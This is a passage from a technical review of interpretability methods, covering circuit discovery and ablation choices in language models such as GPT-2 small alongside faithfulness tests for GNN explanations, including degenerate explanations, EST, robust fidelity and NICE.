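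A mask for a whole task avoids this selection for each prompt. It is an especially strict form of GraphMask's first safeguard, because its edges are the same for every prompt and can't vary with the answer. But a shared mask may describe more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues found a single circuit for a mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts in Llama-3.1 8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the circuits found for each task separately. Those separate circuits scored close to zero or below on each other's task. Almost all of the mixed circuit's edges were in one or both of them, so it was largely a combination of the two.

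The prompts of a single task can also be such a mixture. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates for subject–verb agreement whose circuits shared almost no edges. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components are fairly consistent across a task's prompts, but that removing a task's circuit harms unrelated tasks about as much as the task itself. Some of the consistency may therefore come from components that the model needs for almost everything.

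Rai and colleagues suggest clustering prompts by which edges receive high attribution scores, then finding a circuit for each cluster. The clustering separated different tasks cleanly, and it mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, it wasn't consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. Clustering also can't recover a computation that the attribution scores missed.

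Task-level circuits lack GraphMask's second safeguard. GraphMask uses the output during training, but the rule it learns must keep or drop each edge using only the information available there. ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning all choose edges by their measured or estimated effect on the output, so the choice always draws on later layers. This matters less when outcomes vary across prompts, because a fixed mask can't adapt to each one. In IOI, however, the outcome is nearly always the name that occurs once, so the search can discard whatever would have mattered if the model had output the other name.

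Including more varied outcomes recovers some of this evidence, as the experiments with errors show. A closer equivalent of GraphMask would open or close each edge based on the activations available at that point in the model. De Cao and colleagues' rule does this for the hidden states of individual tokens in BERT, but not for the edges between attention heads and MLP blocks that make up a circuit.

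## Masks that supply the answer themselves

Hindsight bias leaves an explanation with too little evidence, but the evidence it keeps is real, since a black edge does count towards a black majority. In a more serious failure, the selected subgraph contains no evidence, and the answer comes from the choice of subgraph. This can happen in a self-explainable GNN, which has two parts trained together. An extractor $e$ takes the whole graph $G$ and selects a subgraph, which serves as the explanation. A classifier $g$ then predicts the label from that subgraph alone, so the model computes $g(e(G))$. Because the extractor has access to the whole graph, it can compute the label and pass it to the classifier through its choice of nodes.

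### A label hidden in the selection

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, give an example with two classes. Every graph contains some red and blue nodes, plus one green node and one violet node that connect to nothing. The label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones and 0 otherwise. Suppose the extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The model is then always right if the classifier answers 1 for violet and 0 for green.

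For a graph with 30 blue nodes and 20 red ones, the explanation is the violet node, but every graph contains the same violet node, so it can't be the reason for the label. A model with violet and green swapped would work equally well and would give the green node as its explanation for the same graph. Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations degenerate.

The exact bottleneck objective has a similar flaw, since an arbitrary edge can encode the label. Explainers for an already trained GNN avoid it by scoring a subgraph on that GNN's output, and an ordinary GNN isn't normally trained to output 1 in response to a violet node. A self-explainable GNN can still have the flaw because its classifier learns to respond to whatever the extractor selects.

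### When degenerate explanations are optimal

Azzolin and colleagues prove that degenerate explanations can achieve the lowest possible expected loss in five self-explainable designs, including GSAT. The proof requires that the graph fully determines the label and that every graph contains one node per class that the extractor can use as a signal. The extractor must also select at least one node and give each node either full relevance or a fixed baseline value.

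GSAT's penalty explains the result. It is zero for a node kept with the baseline probability $r$. Azzolin and colleagues set $r$ to 0.3 for the coloured graphs, so each node that the extractor always keeps adds $-\log r = 1.20$ to the penalty. Keeping only the violet node therefore gives a penalty of 1.20, while keeping all 50 red and blue nodes would give 60. Both explanations allow perfect predictions, so the penalty favours the violet node even though it is meant to remove irrelevant nodes like this one.

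A second theorem doesn't require the same nodes to occur in every graph. The signals can be subgraphs, and each graph needs to contain only one of the subgraphs assigned to its label. For GSAT and three of the other designs, the loss from selecting these subgraphs is no higher than the loss from selecting the true explanation, as long as the subgraphs are no larger than that explanation. For the fifth design, the two losses are equal regardless of size. The theorems show that these solutions exist, but not that training finds them.

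### Scores that miss them, and one that finds more

Someone who controls the training can also plant degenerate explanations, for instance to hide a model's use of a protected attribute. Azzolin and colleagues tested faithfulness scores on models whose explanations they knew to be degenerate. Each score is computed by changing part of the graph and checking the prediction. A changed prediction counts against the explanation, except when the explanation itself is removed, in which case an unchanged prediction counts against it. The table gives the percentage of these degenerate explanations that each score rejected, as a range over three model designs. Higher is better.

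| Score | What it changes | Coloured nodes | Digits | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Removes everything outside the explanation | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Fid+ | Removes the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| RFid− | Removes random edges outside the explanation | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Suf | Swaps in the surroundings from another graph with the same label | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
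| EST | Removes random nodes and edges outside the explanation | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

The coloured graphs show how a score can fail. If everything except the green node is removed, no red or blue nodes remain. Blue isn't ahead, so the extractor selects the green node again and the prediction stays the same. Deleting edges has no effect because the extractor counts nodes. Swapping in surroundings from a graph with the same label keeps the same majority colour, so the extractor's choice doesn't change. The green node can even look necessary, because without it the classifier doesn't receive its usual signal. Azzolin and colleagues therefore consider tests of necessity unsuitable for finding degenerate explanations.

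Their own score, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), looks for the largest change in the prediction over all graphs $G'$ that lie between the explanation $R$ and the full graph:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two predictions. If the explanation is sufficient, the prediction should stay the same whatever else is in the graph. There are too many graphs containing the explanation to try them all, so the program samples them. It always keeps the explanation, keeps each other node with probability one half, and then keeps each remaining edge with probability one half. Because the score is a maximum, one damaging removal is enough to show that the explanation is insufficient, whereas an average could still be small if most removals were harmless.

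In the graph with 30 blue nodes and 20 red ones, a random half of the nodes lacks a blue majority about 10% of the time, so 50 samples will almost certainly expose the violet node. With 60 blue nodes and 20 red ones, this happens less than once in 100,000 samples, so the test will almost certainly miss the violet node. This probably explains why EST rejects only about half of the explanations on this dataset. For GSAT, taking more samples raised the rejection rate to about 65%.

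EST can also reject a good explanation if one of the sampled graphs is unlike anything in training and the model responds erratically to it. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms in order to miss fewer bad explanations. EST still can't detect irrelevant nodes alongside the relevant ones, and an explanation that includes the whole graph always passes.

### Degenerate explanations in ordinary training

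Azzolin and colleagues then trained the same three designs with their usual losses, choosing settings that gave sparse explanations. Ten combinations of design and dataset became reasonably accurate, and in seven of them EST rejected about half of the explanations or more. EST also rejects some explanations that are merely incomplete, so its rejection rate is not the rate of degenerate explanations. For example, GSAT on the coloured graphs tended to select a single red node or a single blue one. Those colours do matter, but a single node doesn't show that the model has to count.

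Other cases were clearly degenerate. SMGNN classified handwritten digits with 86.8% accuracy while highlighting the background. In a sentiment test where every sentence contained a comma and a full stop, one DIR model selected those two marks for negative sentences. But GSAT highlighted the digits themselves, and SMGNN selected emotional words such as "worst" and "tragic" in the sentiment test. The same design can therefore give good explanations on one dataset and degenerate ones on another, and a user can't tell which kind they have from accuracy alone.

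Researchers studying text had found this failure by 2019. One proposed remedy trains a second predictor to find the label in whatever the extractor leaves out, and penalises the extractor when that predictor succeeds. This would expose the violet node, because the remaining nodes still reveal the label. DiscoGP's completeness term applies a similar idea to circuits. The remedy isn't a full solution, since DIR includes a safeguard of this type and still produced degenerate explanations.

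### What a fixed mask can encode

A circuit's mask is the same for every prompt, so it cannot signal the answer as the violet node does. The language model's weights also stay fixed, so no part of the model can learn a code. Even an amortised method can keep the mask the same across prompts. *MechRL* (2026) trains a single policy to remove edges for many behaviours, but it produces one circuit per behaviour. Methods that search for a separate circuit on each prompt are more like self-explainable GNNs, because their selection can vary with the answer.

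A fixed mask can still add information about the task, by assembling a rule that the intact model doesn't use. The number of bits needed to specify the mask limits how much it can add. A hard mask over $M$ edges needs at most $M$ bits, and one that keeps exactly $k$ of them needs

$$\log_2 \binom{M}{k}$$

Bhaskar and colleagues compared circuits that keep 3.4% of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Specifying which edges such a circuit keeps takes about 6,800 bits. The answers to 200 prompts, each a choice between two names, contain at most 200 bits, far fewer than the mask could hold in principle. In practice a mask can store much less than 6,800 bits of answers, because it can only combine what the model's components already compute.

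A mask can't memorise the answers to far more prompts than it has bits. If the answers to $n$ prompts were random, the chance that any of $2^b$ masks reproduced them all would be at most $2^{b-n}$, which is negligible for 6,800 bits and 100,000 prompts. But the answers in IOI follow a short rule, and a mask that assembled this rule from the model's parts would also work on new prompts. Large or held-out sets of prompts therefore rule out memorising, but they don't show that the rule came from the model rather than the mask.

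Masks over weights have far more capacity. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) learned masks over 12.8 million weights in BERT-Small, a small language model. One mask kept only 68,641 weights, but specifying which ones takes over 600,000 bits.

### Random networks as controls

The clearest evidence that a mask can supply a skill comes from networks with random weights, which never learned the skill. In 2019 and 2020, researchers found that choosing which random weights to keep, without changing their values, could produce networks that performed well. Lepori and colleagues cite 2020 work by Ramanujan and colleagues as the demonstration. Training a mask on a random network can therefore serve as a control, as in Wei and colleagues' study of speech models.

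Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) included this control when they introduced Subnetwork Probing in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. They learned masks over BERT's neurons, together with a new output layer, for three language tasks. They then repeated the training on BERT with random layers but its original word vectors, and on a fully random BERT. The scores are percentages.

| Task | Pretrained BERT | Random layers | Everything random |
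|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parsing sentences | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The 87.5% score on parts of speech came from random layers, so a score that high is not by itself good evidence of a mechanism. Much of it probably comes from the word vectors and the new output layer, since a word's identity often reveals its part of speech. Pretraining makes a much larger difference in parsing, which depends more on context. Conmy and colleagues dropped the trained output layer when they adapted Subnetwork Probing to circuits, which removed one possible source of the answer.

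Cao and colleagues also limited the mask's capacity directly. They used one gate for each of BERT's 72 large weight matrices, and the resulting 72-bit mask still gave high accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and parsing. So the masks didn't need their full capacity to do well on pretrained BERT.

Lepori and colleagues found that removing a subnetwork can reveal more than running it alone. They trained models to find the odd one out among four sentences or images, a task that combines two simpler rules, and then learned a mask that selects a subnetwork for one of the rules. If the model handles the rules separately, the subnetwork alone should perform better on that rule than on the other, and removing it should reduce the model's performance more on that rule than on the other.

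In random networks, mask training also found subnetworks that followed one rule and not the other. But removing such a subnetwork from a random ResNet-50, an image model, reduced performance on everything to chance. In random BERT-Small, the remaining network often did well on the rule whose subnetwork had been removed and badly on the other, the reverse of the expected pattern. Mask training can therefore find a subnetwork that follows one rule even where there is no mechanism to find, but testing what remained after removing the subnetwork helped distinguish trained models from random ones.

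A method that trains nothing should be less able to supply the answer itself, and *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It looks for interpretable features in the raw dimensions of language models, without learning a mask. None of 175 features reached its threshold in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in a random Mistral 7B. The result isn't a baseline for mask training, because it covers features and not circuits, but it shows that a search of a random transformer can find almost nothing.

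### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Training a model whose circuits are small to begin with also leaves less room for misleading masks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They studied 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

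For each task, Gao and colleagues learn one hard mask over individual neurons and channels and apply it to every prompt and token. They freeze each removed node at its average activation over the pretraining data and look for the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss. The circuits in their sparse-weight transformers are about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predict text equally well. Sparse weights don't always have this effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation, although pruning a vision transformer differs from training a sparse language model.

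The circuit for closing a string has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues also checked their circuits against the intact model. Removing a circuit while leaving everything else in place severely damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the text so far. A long list should dilute this average and cause a mistake, and the intact model did make that mistake. This is stronger evidence than low loss, because the circuit predicted an error that its training hadn't rewarded.

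The mask can still contribute to the answer under this pruning method. The pruning loss rewards correct answers rather than agreement with the model, so a circuit can lower the loss by doing the task in a way the model doesn't. After pruning, Gao and colleagues rescale and shift the final logits to make the probabilities more accurate, and they say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

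A mask can create a behaviour that the model doesn't have even when the network is trained rather than random. In a 2026 replication on small language models trained on simple stories, the sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits that looked interpretable. But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10.

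The circuits for real tasks could also work differently from the model. In the pronoun task, an attention head in the intact model focused on the name. After pruning, the head attended equally to every token, and it worked only because the remaining nodes carried almost no signal except at names. Someone studying only the circuit would have missed that the model locates the name.

On a simplified version of IOI, pruning produced circuits that behaved differently from the intact model. Sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" should continue with the pronoun for the first person named. All the sentences used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both people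 had the same gender. The intact model gave it 81% probability on average, so it can't have been using that shortcut.

The replication zeroed the removed nodes because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Its results therefore don't prove that the published circuits are wrong, but they do show that a small circuit with a plausible interpretation can come from the pruning procedure. The shortcut circuits would have passed any test on the kind of sentence used to find them.

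### Removed parts that cancel out

A mask can also get the right output by removing important parts whose effects cancel out. Suppose three components add $+2$, $+5$ and $-5$ to the logit difference, for a total of 2. A circuit with only the first component also scores 2, so it appears to match the model perfectly. But removing either of the other two alone from the full model would change the total by 5, while removing the first would change it by only 2.

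A search over many components can easily find such combinations on a single prompt. For example, 40 components that each contribute between $-5$ and $5$, in steps of 0.01, have about a trillion subsets but only 40,001 possible totals, so an average of 27 million subsets share each total. If the totals must match on two unrelated prompts, the average falls to about 700, and with three it is well below one. But prompts from a single template are related, so each new one may add only a weak constraint.

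This ambiguity matters in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which searches for a separate circuit on each of 16 prompts. With 20 neurons, the circuits had an average faithfulness of 1.01, where 1 means the target token has the same probability as in the full model. The score can exceed 1 when the neurons left out lower that probability on balance, so a score near 1 could mean either that those neurons don't matter or that their effects cancel. Removing the selected neurons typically cut the target's probability to 12% of its original value, which shows that they matter but doesn't settle whether the others do.

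Gao and colleagues argue that replacing activations with averages should harm a model more often than it helps, so it is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are. This argument is reasonable for a set of nodes chosen in advance, but less convincing after a search through many sets, because the search selects the sets for which the replacement happens to help.

One remedy is to remove random subsets of what is outside the circuit, instead of removing all of it every time. Researchers already do this when splitting a model's weights into simpler parts. In the example with three components, removing the second and third independently with probability one half gives the right total in half of the trials, $-3$ in a quarter and 7 in a quarter. The average total is still 2, so the test has to measure the error in each trial. EST similarly keeps the explanation and varies what else is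 present. The random gates in Edge Pruning don't provide this check, because by the end of training most gates outside the circuit are almost always closed.

Random removal would also expose the nonsense task, because the model returns to predicting "he" or "she" when most of it is still in place, whatever the circuit does on its own. An adversarial search for the most damaging subset can find rarer failures, but it can also break a good circuit by exploiting noise. Researchers limit this by using one subset for a whole batch of prompts.

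Neither version would catch every error. The pronoun circuit without an attention pattern might pass, because its remaining nodes carry the name whether the head focuses on it or spreads its attention evenly. Finding that error requires comparing both the circuit's output and its internal activations with those of the intact model.

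## What takes the place of a removed edge

Every test of an explanation subgraph or a circuit removes something and runs the model on the rest. The result is informative only if the model processes the altered graph or activations roughly as it processes normal ones. Training does not guarantee this for anything out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike what the model processed during training. A changed output may mean that the removed part mattered, or only that the altered graph or activations were OOD.

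### Fragments of molecules

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) uses mutagenic molecules to show how different a fragment can be from the graphs a GNN was trained on. If the NO₂ group explains the label, the explanation has only two edges, whereas the GNN learned from whole molecules. Its low error rate is an average over whole molecules, so it is not evidence that the GNN is accurate on a graph with two edges.

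*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) examined the effect of such fragments inside a GNN, using the vector that the GNN computes for a whole graph before it predicts the label. The vectors for fragments of toxic molecules lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and the GNN classified the fragments as non-toxic even though they were toxic groups. The distances come from two-dimensional projections, which can be misleading, but the wrong predictions also suggest that the GNN treats the fragments like non-toxic molecules. A test that keeps only the explanation would count these correct explanations as failures.

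The problem also distorts comparisons between explainers. Amara and colleagues ranked them by plain fidelity, measured as the change in the prediction when the GNN is given only the explanation. On graphs made from images of digits, the worst possible explainer, a control that inverts the true importance of every edge, ranked first. On one synthetic dataset, random scores ranked first. On five of the six datasets, the top three also changed depending on whether the program deleted edges outright or set their weights to zero and left all the nodes in place.

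### Retraining on reduced graphs

GInX-Eval tries to remove the strangeness by letting the GNN get used to reduced graphs. For each explainer, Amara and colleagues delete the top-ranked share $t$ of edges from every training and test graph. They then fine-tune the GNN, which means training it a little further, on the reduced training graphs. The score is its error rate on the reduced test graphs:

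$$\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{test accuracy after removing the top } t$$

A high score suggests that the explainer found edges the GNN needs. Amara and colleagues checked this on synthetic graphs that contain either a house or a grid. When they removed the irrelevant edges first, the original GNN got worse even though it had lost no evidence, while the fine-tuned GNN did not get worse. On the molecules, removing 90% of the edges in order of true importance reduced accuracy by 25 percentage points without fine-tuning and by 18 with it.

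Plain fidelity had generally favoured gradient-based methods and occlusion (which measures the effect of removing one part at a time), but under GInX-Eval these did worse than GNNExplainer on every dataset but one. Deleting random edges also did more damage than deleting the edges chosen by integrated gradients or PGExplainer.

That last comparison is less damning than it sounds, because on all but one dataset, deleting random edges also did about as much damage as deleting the true explanation. Amara and colleagues suggest that the informative edges are strongly correlated, so losing a few of them is enough to do the damage. Whatever the reason, a score that barely separates the true explanation from random edges can't show much about explainers that fall between the two.

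A deeper objection is that fine-tuning produces a different model. Suppose a molecule contains both NO₂ and NH₂, and the original GNN relied only on NO₂. Once the NO₂ groups are removed, the fine-tuned GNN can learn to use NH₂, which makes NO₂ look unimportant. The score measures how much evidence about the label remains in the graph, not what the original GNN used. The deletions can even add evidence. If an explainer deletes one kind of edge from toxic molecules and another kind from harmless ones, the fine-tuned GNN can learn to predict the label from which kind is missing, much as a self-explainable GNN's classifier learns the meaning of a violet node.

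Amara and colleagues recommend the procedure only as an occasional check because it takes a lot of computation. Zheng and colleagues rule out retraining altogether, since the person evaluating an explanation often can't retrain the model.

### Removing a little at a time

Zheng and colleagues instead keep the GNN fixed and make the removals smaller. Let $R$ be the explanation, $G-R$ the rest of the graph, and $E_\alpha$ an operation that keeps each edge with probability $\alpha$. Their robust fidelity scores are

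$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(Y \mid G) - P(Y \mid G - E_{\alpha_1}(R))\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(Y \mid G) - P(Y \mid R + E_{\alpha_2}(G-R))\big]$$

where $P$ is the GNN's probability for the label. In their experiments $\alpha_1$ is 0.1 and $\alpha_2$ is 0.9, so each test removes about a tenth of the edges, from the explanation in the first score and from its surroundings in the second. A good explanation should give a high first score and a low second one. Setting $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=0$ gives back the plain scores, which remove everything. At the other extreme, $\alpha_1=0$ and $\alpha_2=1$, the test removes nothing. The graph is then perfectly realistic, and both scores are always 0.

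The ideal score would be the mutual information between the graph and the GNN's prediction, given that the explanation is present. This is zero when nothing else in the graph affects the prediction. Nobody can compute it for realistic graphs, so Zheng and colleagues ask only that a practical score rank explanations in the same order. They prove that theirs does so for an idealised task in which each class has its own motif and the GNN becomes less reliable as more edges separate a graph from typical ones. In this task, for large graphs and few removals, the first score minus the second rises with the chance that the explainer returns the right motif.

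To test the scores empirically, they took true explanations, deleted up to 90% of their edges and added irrelevant ones. They then computed the rank correlation between each score and the edit distance, which is the number of changes separating the damaged explanation from the true one. Ideally, the first score falls as the distance grows (a correlation of −1) and the second rises (a correlation of 1). GCN and GIN are two common GNN designs.

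| GNN and dataset | First score, plain | First score, robust | Second score, plain | Second score, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, trees with cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, trees with grids | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, two motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, molecules | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, trees with cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
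| GIN, trees with grids | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
| GIN, two motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, molecules | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

Robust fidelity is nearly perfect in seven of the eight rows and almost exactly backwards in the eighth. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on that task. A user without the true explanations could not notice the reversal.

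Each correlation also comes from a narrow test that compares only six levels of damage to the true explanation, with the share of added edges held fixed. Irrelevant edges don't lower the score under either version, and an explanation that contains the whole graph still gets a perfect score.

Small removals also have drawbacks. For the two-edge NO₂ explanation, removing each edge with probability 0.1 leaves both in place 81% of the time, so the first score stays small even if the group is decisive. The removals used for the second score are too small to expose many degenerate explanations, as Azzolin and colleagues showed with coloured graphs.

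### Something in place of the edge

When GraphMask removes an edge, it replaces the edge's message with a learned vector, so the number of messages stays the same. Schlichtkrull and colleagues observe that a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when a node has only a few. If a node normally adds up 20 messages and a mask leaves two, the sum shrinks by about a factor of ten, even if the other 18 carried no useful information.

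This vector could in principle do the GNN's work, but Schlichtkrull and colleagues' question-answering results suggest that it does little of it. Accuracy barely changed when they kept only the edges that GraphMask selected, but it fell from 58.6% to 45.2% when they dropped those edges too. However, because the vector is trained to preserve the output, it can absorb whatever the messages in a layer have in common, and the explanation will then leave that out.

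Another approach completes the explanation into a realistic graph. The simplest way is to attach it to the surroundings of a different graph, as in one of the scores Azzolin and colleagues tested. The join may look unrealistic, and the new surroundings contain evidence that can also affect the prediction. Learned generators are meant to avoid unrealistic joins. D4Explainer uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into plausible graphs. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* presents ProxyExplainer, which produces substitutes that resemble the training data.

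In a 2026 comparison on eight molecule datasets, these two averaged 66.0% and 65.4% at ranking true explanation edges above others, where guessing gives 50%. PGExplainer, which isn't designed to keep its graphs realistic, averaged 73.8%. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival method, but it suggests that realistic graphs alone don't produce good explanations.

### Noise of the same length

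Luo, Yin and colleagues presented that rival method in *NICE* (August 2026). They blame part of the problem on the mask itself. To rule out bad explanations as the cause, they masked graphs with the true explanation, and the GNN's vector for the graph still moved away from the original. They attribute this shift to the way masking shrinks messages.

Let $\rho_e$ be the mask value of edge $e$ and $\eta_e$ its share of the total squared length of the messages in a layer. Multiplying each message by its mask value changes the average squared length by the factor

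$$1 - \sum_e (1-\rho_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

A mask value of 0.5 on every edge cuts it to a quarter. Luo, Yin and colleagues state this factor as an upper limit for every layer. After the first layer, this limit needs further assumptions, because removing one of two messages that cancel can make a node's vector longer. But in their measurements, the messages shrank from the first layer on, and the gap persisted or widened with depth.

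NICE replaces a message $m$ with a mixture of the message and noise:

$$\tilde m = \sqrt{\rho}\,m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\epsilon$$

The noise $\epsilon$ has the same length as $m$ but a random direction, and the square roots keep the expected squared length constant for every $\rho$. The method learns a small set of gates that preserves the predicted class under many noise samples. It then scores each edge by how much restoring that edge helps along the path from pure noise to those gates. On the eight sets of molecules, NICE averaged 84.0% at ranking edges, and the next best method averaged 76.4%.

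One of the paper's own controls raises a doubt about the noise. Luo, Yin and colleagues measured how far the prediction deteriorated when they kept either the true explanation or random edges. On a task about the number of rings in a molecule, ordinary masking gave 0.57 for the true explanation and 0.59 for random edges, while noise gave 0.02 and 0.04. On a related task, masking gave 0.36 and 0.48, and noise gave 0.14 and 0.13. Luo, Yin and colleagues count the small figures as an advantage. But a perturbation is useful for explanation only if keeping the wrong edges does more harm than keeping the right ones, and the noise did little harm either way. NICE still ranked edges well on both tasks, so its learned gates must respond to differences that this control doesn't show.

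The noise may be so mild because it preserves the length of each message, which can carry evidence. The noise is also not fully realistic, because many GNNs set negative numbers in their vectors to zero before passing them on, while a vector with a random direction usually has some negative entries.

### Deletion and false information

Ablating a transformer component changes the activations but not the prompt, so the OOD problem occurs in the activations rather than the input. Li and Janson divide the harm from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of what the component carried about the prompt, and only this part measures the component's importance. Spoofing is the effect of false information in the replacement. This information can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it can conflict with information from the remaining components and push later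 activations into a state the model wasn't trained on.

Zero, mean, independent resample and optimal ablation all use a replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt. They therefore delete the same information, and any difference in harm between them comes from spoofing. Li and Janson prove that the optimal constant never does more harm than the other replacements, because the average loss under a random replacement is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest term.

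They then measured the loss from ablating each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small on IOI. The last column of the table shows the loss under optimal ablation divided by the loss under each alternative, for the median component.

| Replacement | Realistic by itself | Fits the parts that remain | Optimal loss as a share of this loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Often not | Only by luck | 11.1% |
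| Mean over IOI prompts | Not always | Partly | 33.0% |
| Another IOI prompt | Yes | Often not | 17.7% |
| Paired corrupted prompt | Yes | Mostly | 88.9% |
| Optimal constant | Not always | As far as a constant can | 100% |

By this measure, most of the harm from zero, mean and resample ablation is spoofing. The paired prompt does much better because it shares most of its words with the clean prompt, but this also means it doesn't delete everything. Optimal ablation ranks components in nearly the same order as the paired prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation. Li and Janson also report that circuit discovery with optimal ablation gives smaller circuits with lower loss.

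Replacing removed edges with zero causes a particular problem in GPT-2, because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each head or MLP block reads it. If the stream is the sum of ten unrelated contributions of equal length and an ablation sets nine to zero, the rescaling makes the remaining one about 3.2 times as strong as before. This is nearly the opposite of the shrinking that Luo, Yin and colleagues found in GNNs.

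A mean can also be a value that never occurs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose mean is the empty centre. The paper recommends resampling to avoid the out-of-distribution problem. Resampling does avoid it for each activation alone, since the model produced that activation on some prompt, but the combination of resampled activations may still be impossible.

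### Two heads that contradict each other

The IOI circuit detects the repeated name through two routes, Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads. As a simplification, suppose each route sends the S-Inhibition Heads a single number, which is 1 if a name repeats and 0 if it doesn't. The two numbers are then equal on every prompt. Both are 1 for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and both are 0 for the corrupted prompt about Alice, Bob and Carol.

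Now test a circuit that keeps the Duplicate Token Heads and leaves out the Induction Heads. Resampling takes the Induction Heads' number from the corrupted prompt, so the S-Inhibition Heads receive 1 from one route and 0 from the other. Both values are realistic, but no prompt produces them together. The outcome depends on how the S-Inhibition Heads combine them:

| Rule for combining | Both 1 | Both 0 | Ablated: 1 and 0 |
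|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three models with these rules would behave identically on every prompt, yet in the test the induction heads would appear unnecessary in the first model and essential in the third. The test detects a real difference in the weights, but that difference never affects what the models do in normal use.

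Optimal ablation avoids the contradiction, but unhelpfully makes the Induction Heads look unnecessary in all three models. A name repeats in every IOI prompt, so the best constant for the Induction Heads is 1, and all three models work normally with it. Like an average over IOI prompts, this constant preserves the information that a name repeats. In GPT-2 the signals are vectors that also depend on where the names are, so neither result would be as clean as in this example.

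### Circuit scores under different ablations

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, show that the replacement value is only one of several choices that affect a circuit's score. Researchers also choose how finely to divide the model and whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths. They can ablate at every token or only at some, and either the circuit or everything else. They can also destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two made all these choices the same way.

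They found that scores are highly sensitive to such choices, even ones that seem minor. Their main case is the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, which Wang and colleagues described as a set of edges but tested by ablating nodes. The node test is more lenient than that description implies, because two heads in the circuit can still communicate along an edge that the circuit leaves out.

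The direction of the test matters for a similar reason. If a researcher starts from the corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's heads to their clean values, the clean signal can spread from those heads along any edge. Starting from the clean prompt and replacing every edge outside the circuit confines the signal to the circuit.

Changing only the value that replaces a removed edge can change whether a circuit appears to match the model. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Edge Pruning's IOI circuit overshot the model under mean ablation but matched it almost exactly under resampling.

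Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation helps define the task a circuit has to perform, so no single method is correct and researchers should say exactly what they are claiming. Li and Janson, by contrast, consider optimal ablation the canonical choice. The two positions fit different questions. Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do on IOI without a component, but finding out how the model uses a repeated name requires a comparison with prompts in which no name repeats.

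### Pruning against patching

Yu and colleagues, who developed DiscoGP, reject most of these replacements. They argue that a circuit should work with everything else set to zero, which they call pruning, and that patching in other activations is too lenient. They compared what each edge carries on clean and corrupted IOI prompts and found an average cosine similarity of 0.996. The similarity was 0.943 when they used a mean instead of the corrupted prompt, and 0.597 when they used an unrelated sentence. They conclude that a patched edge may still carry much of the information it is supposed to have lost.

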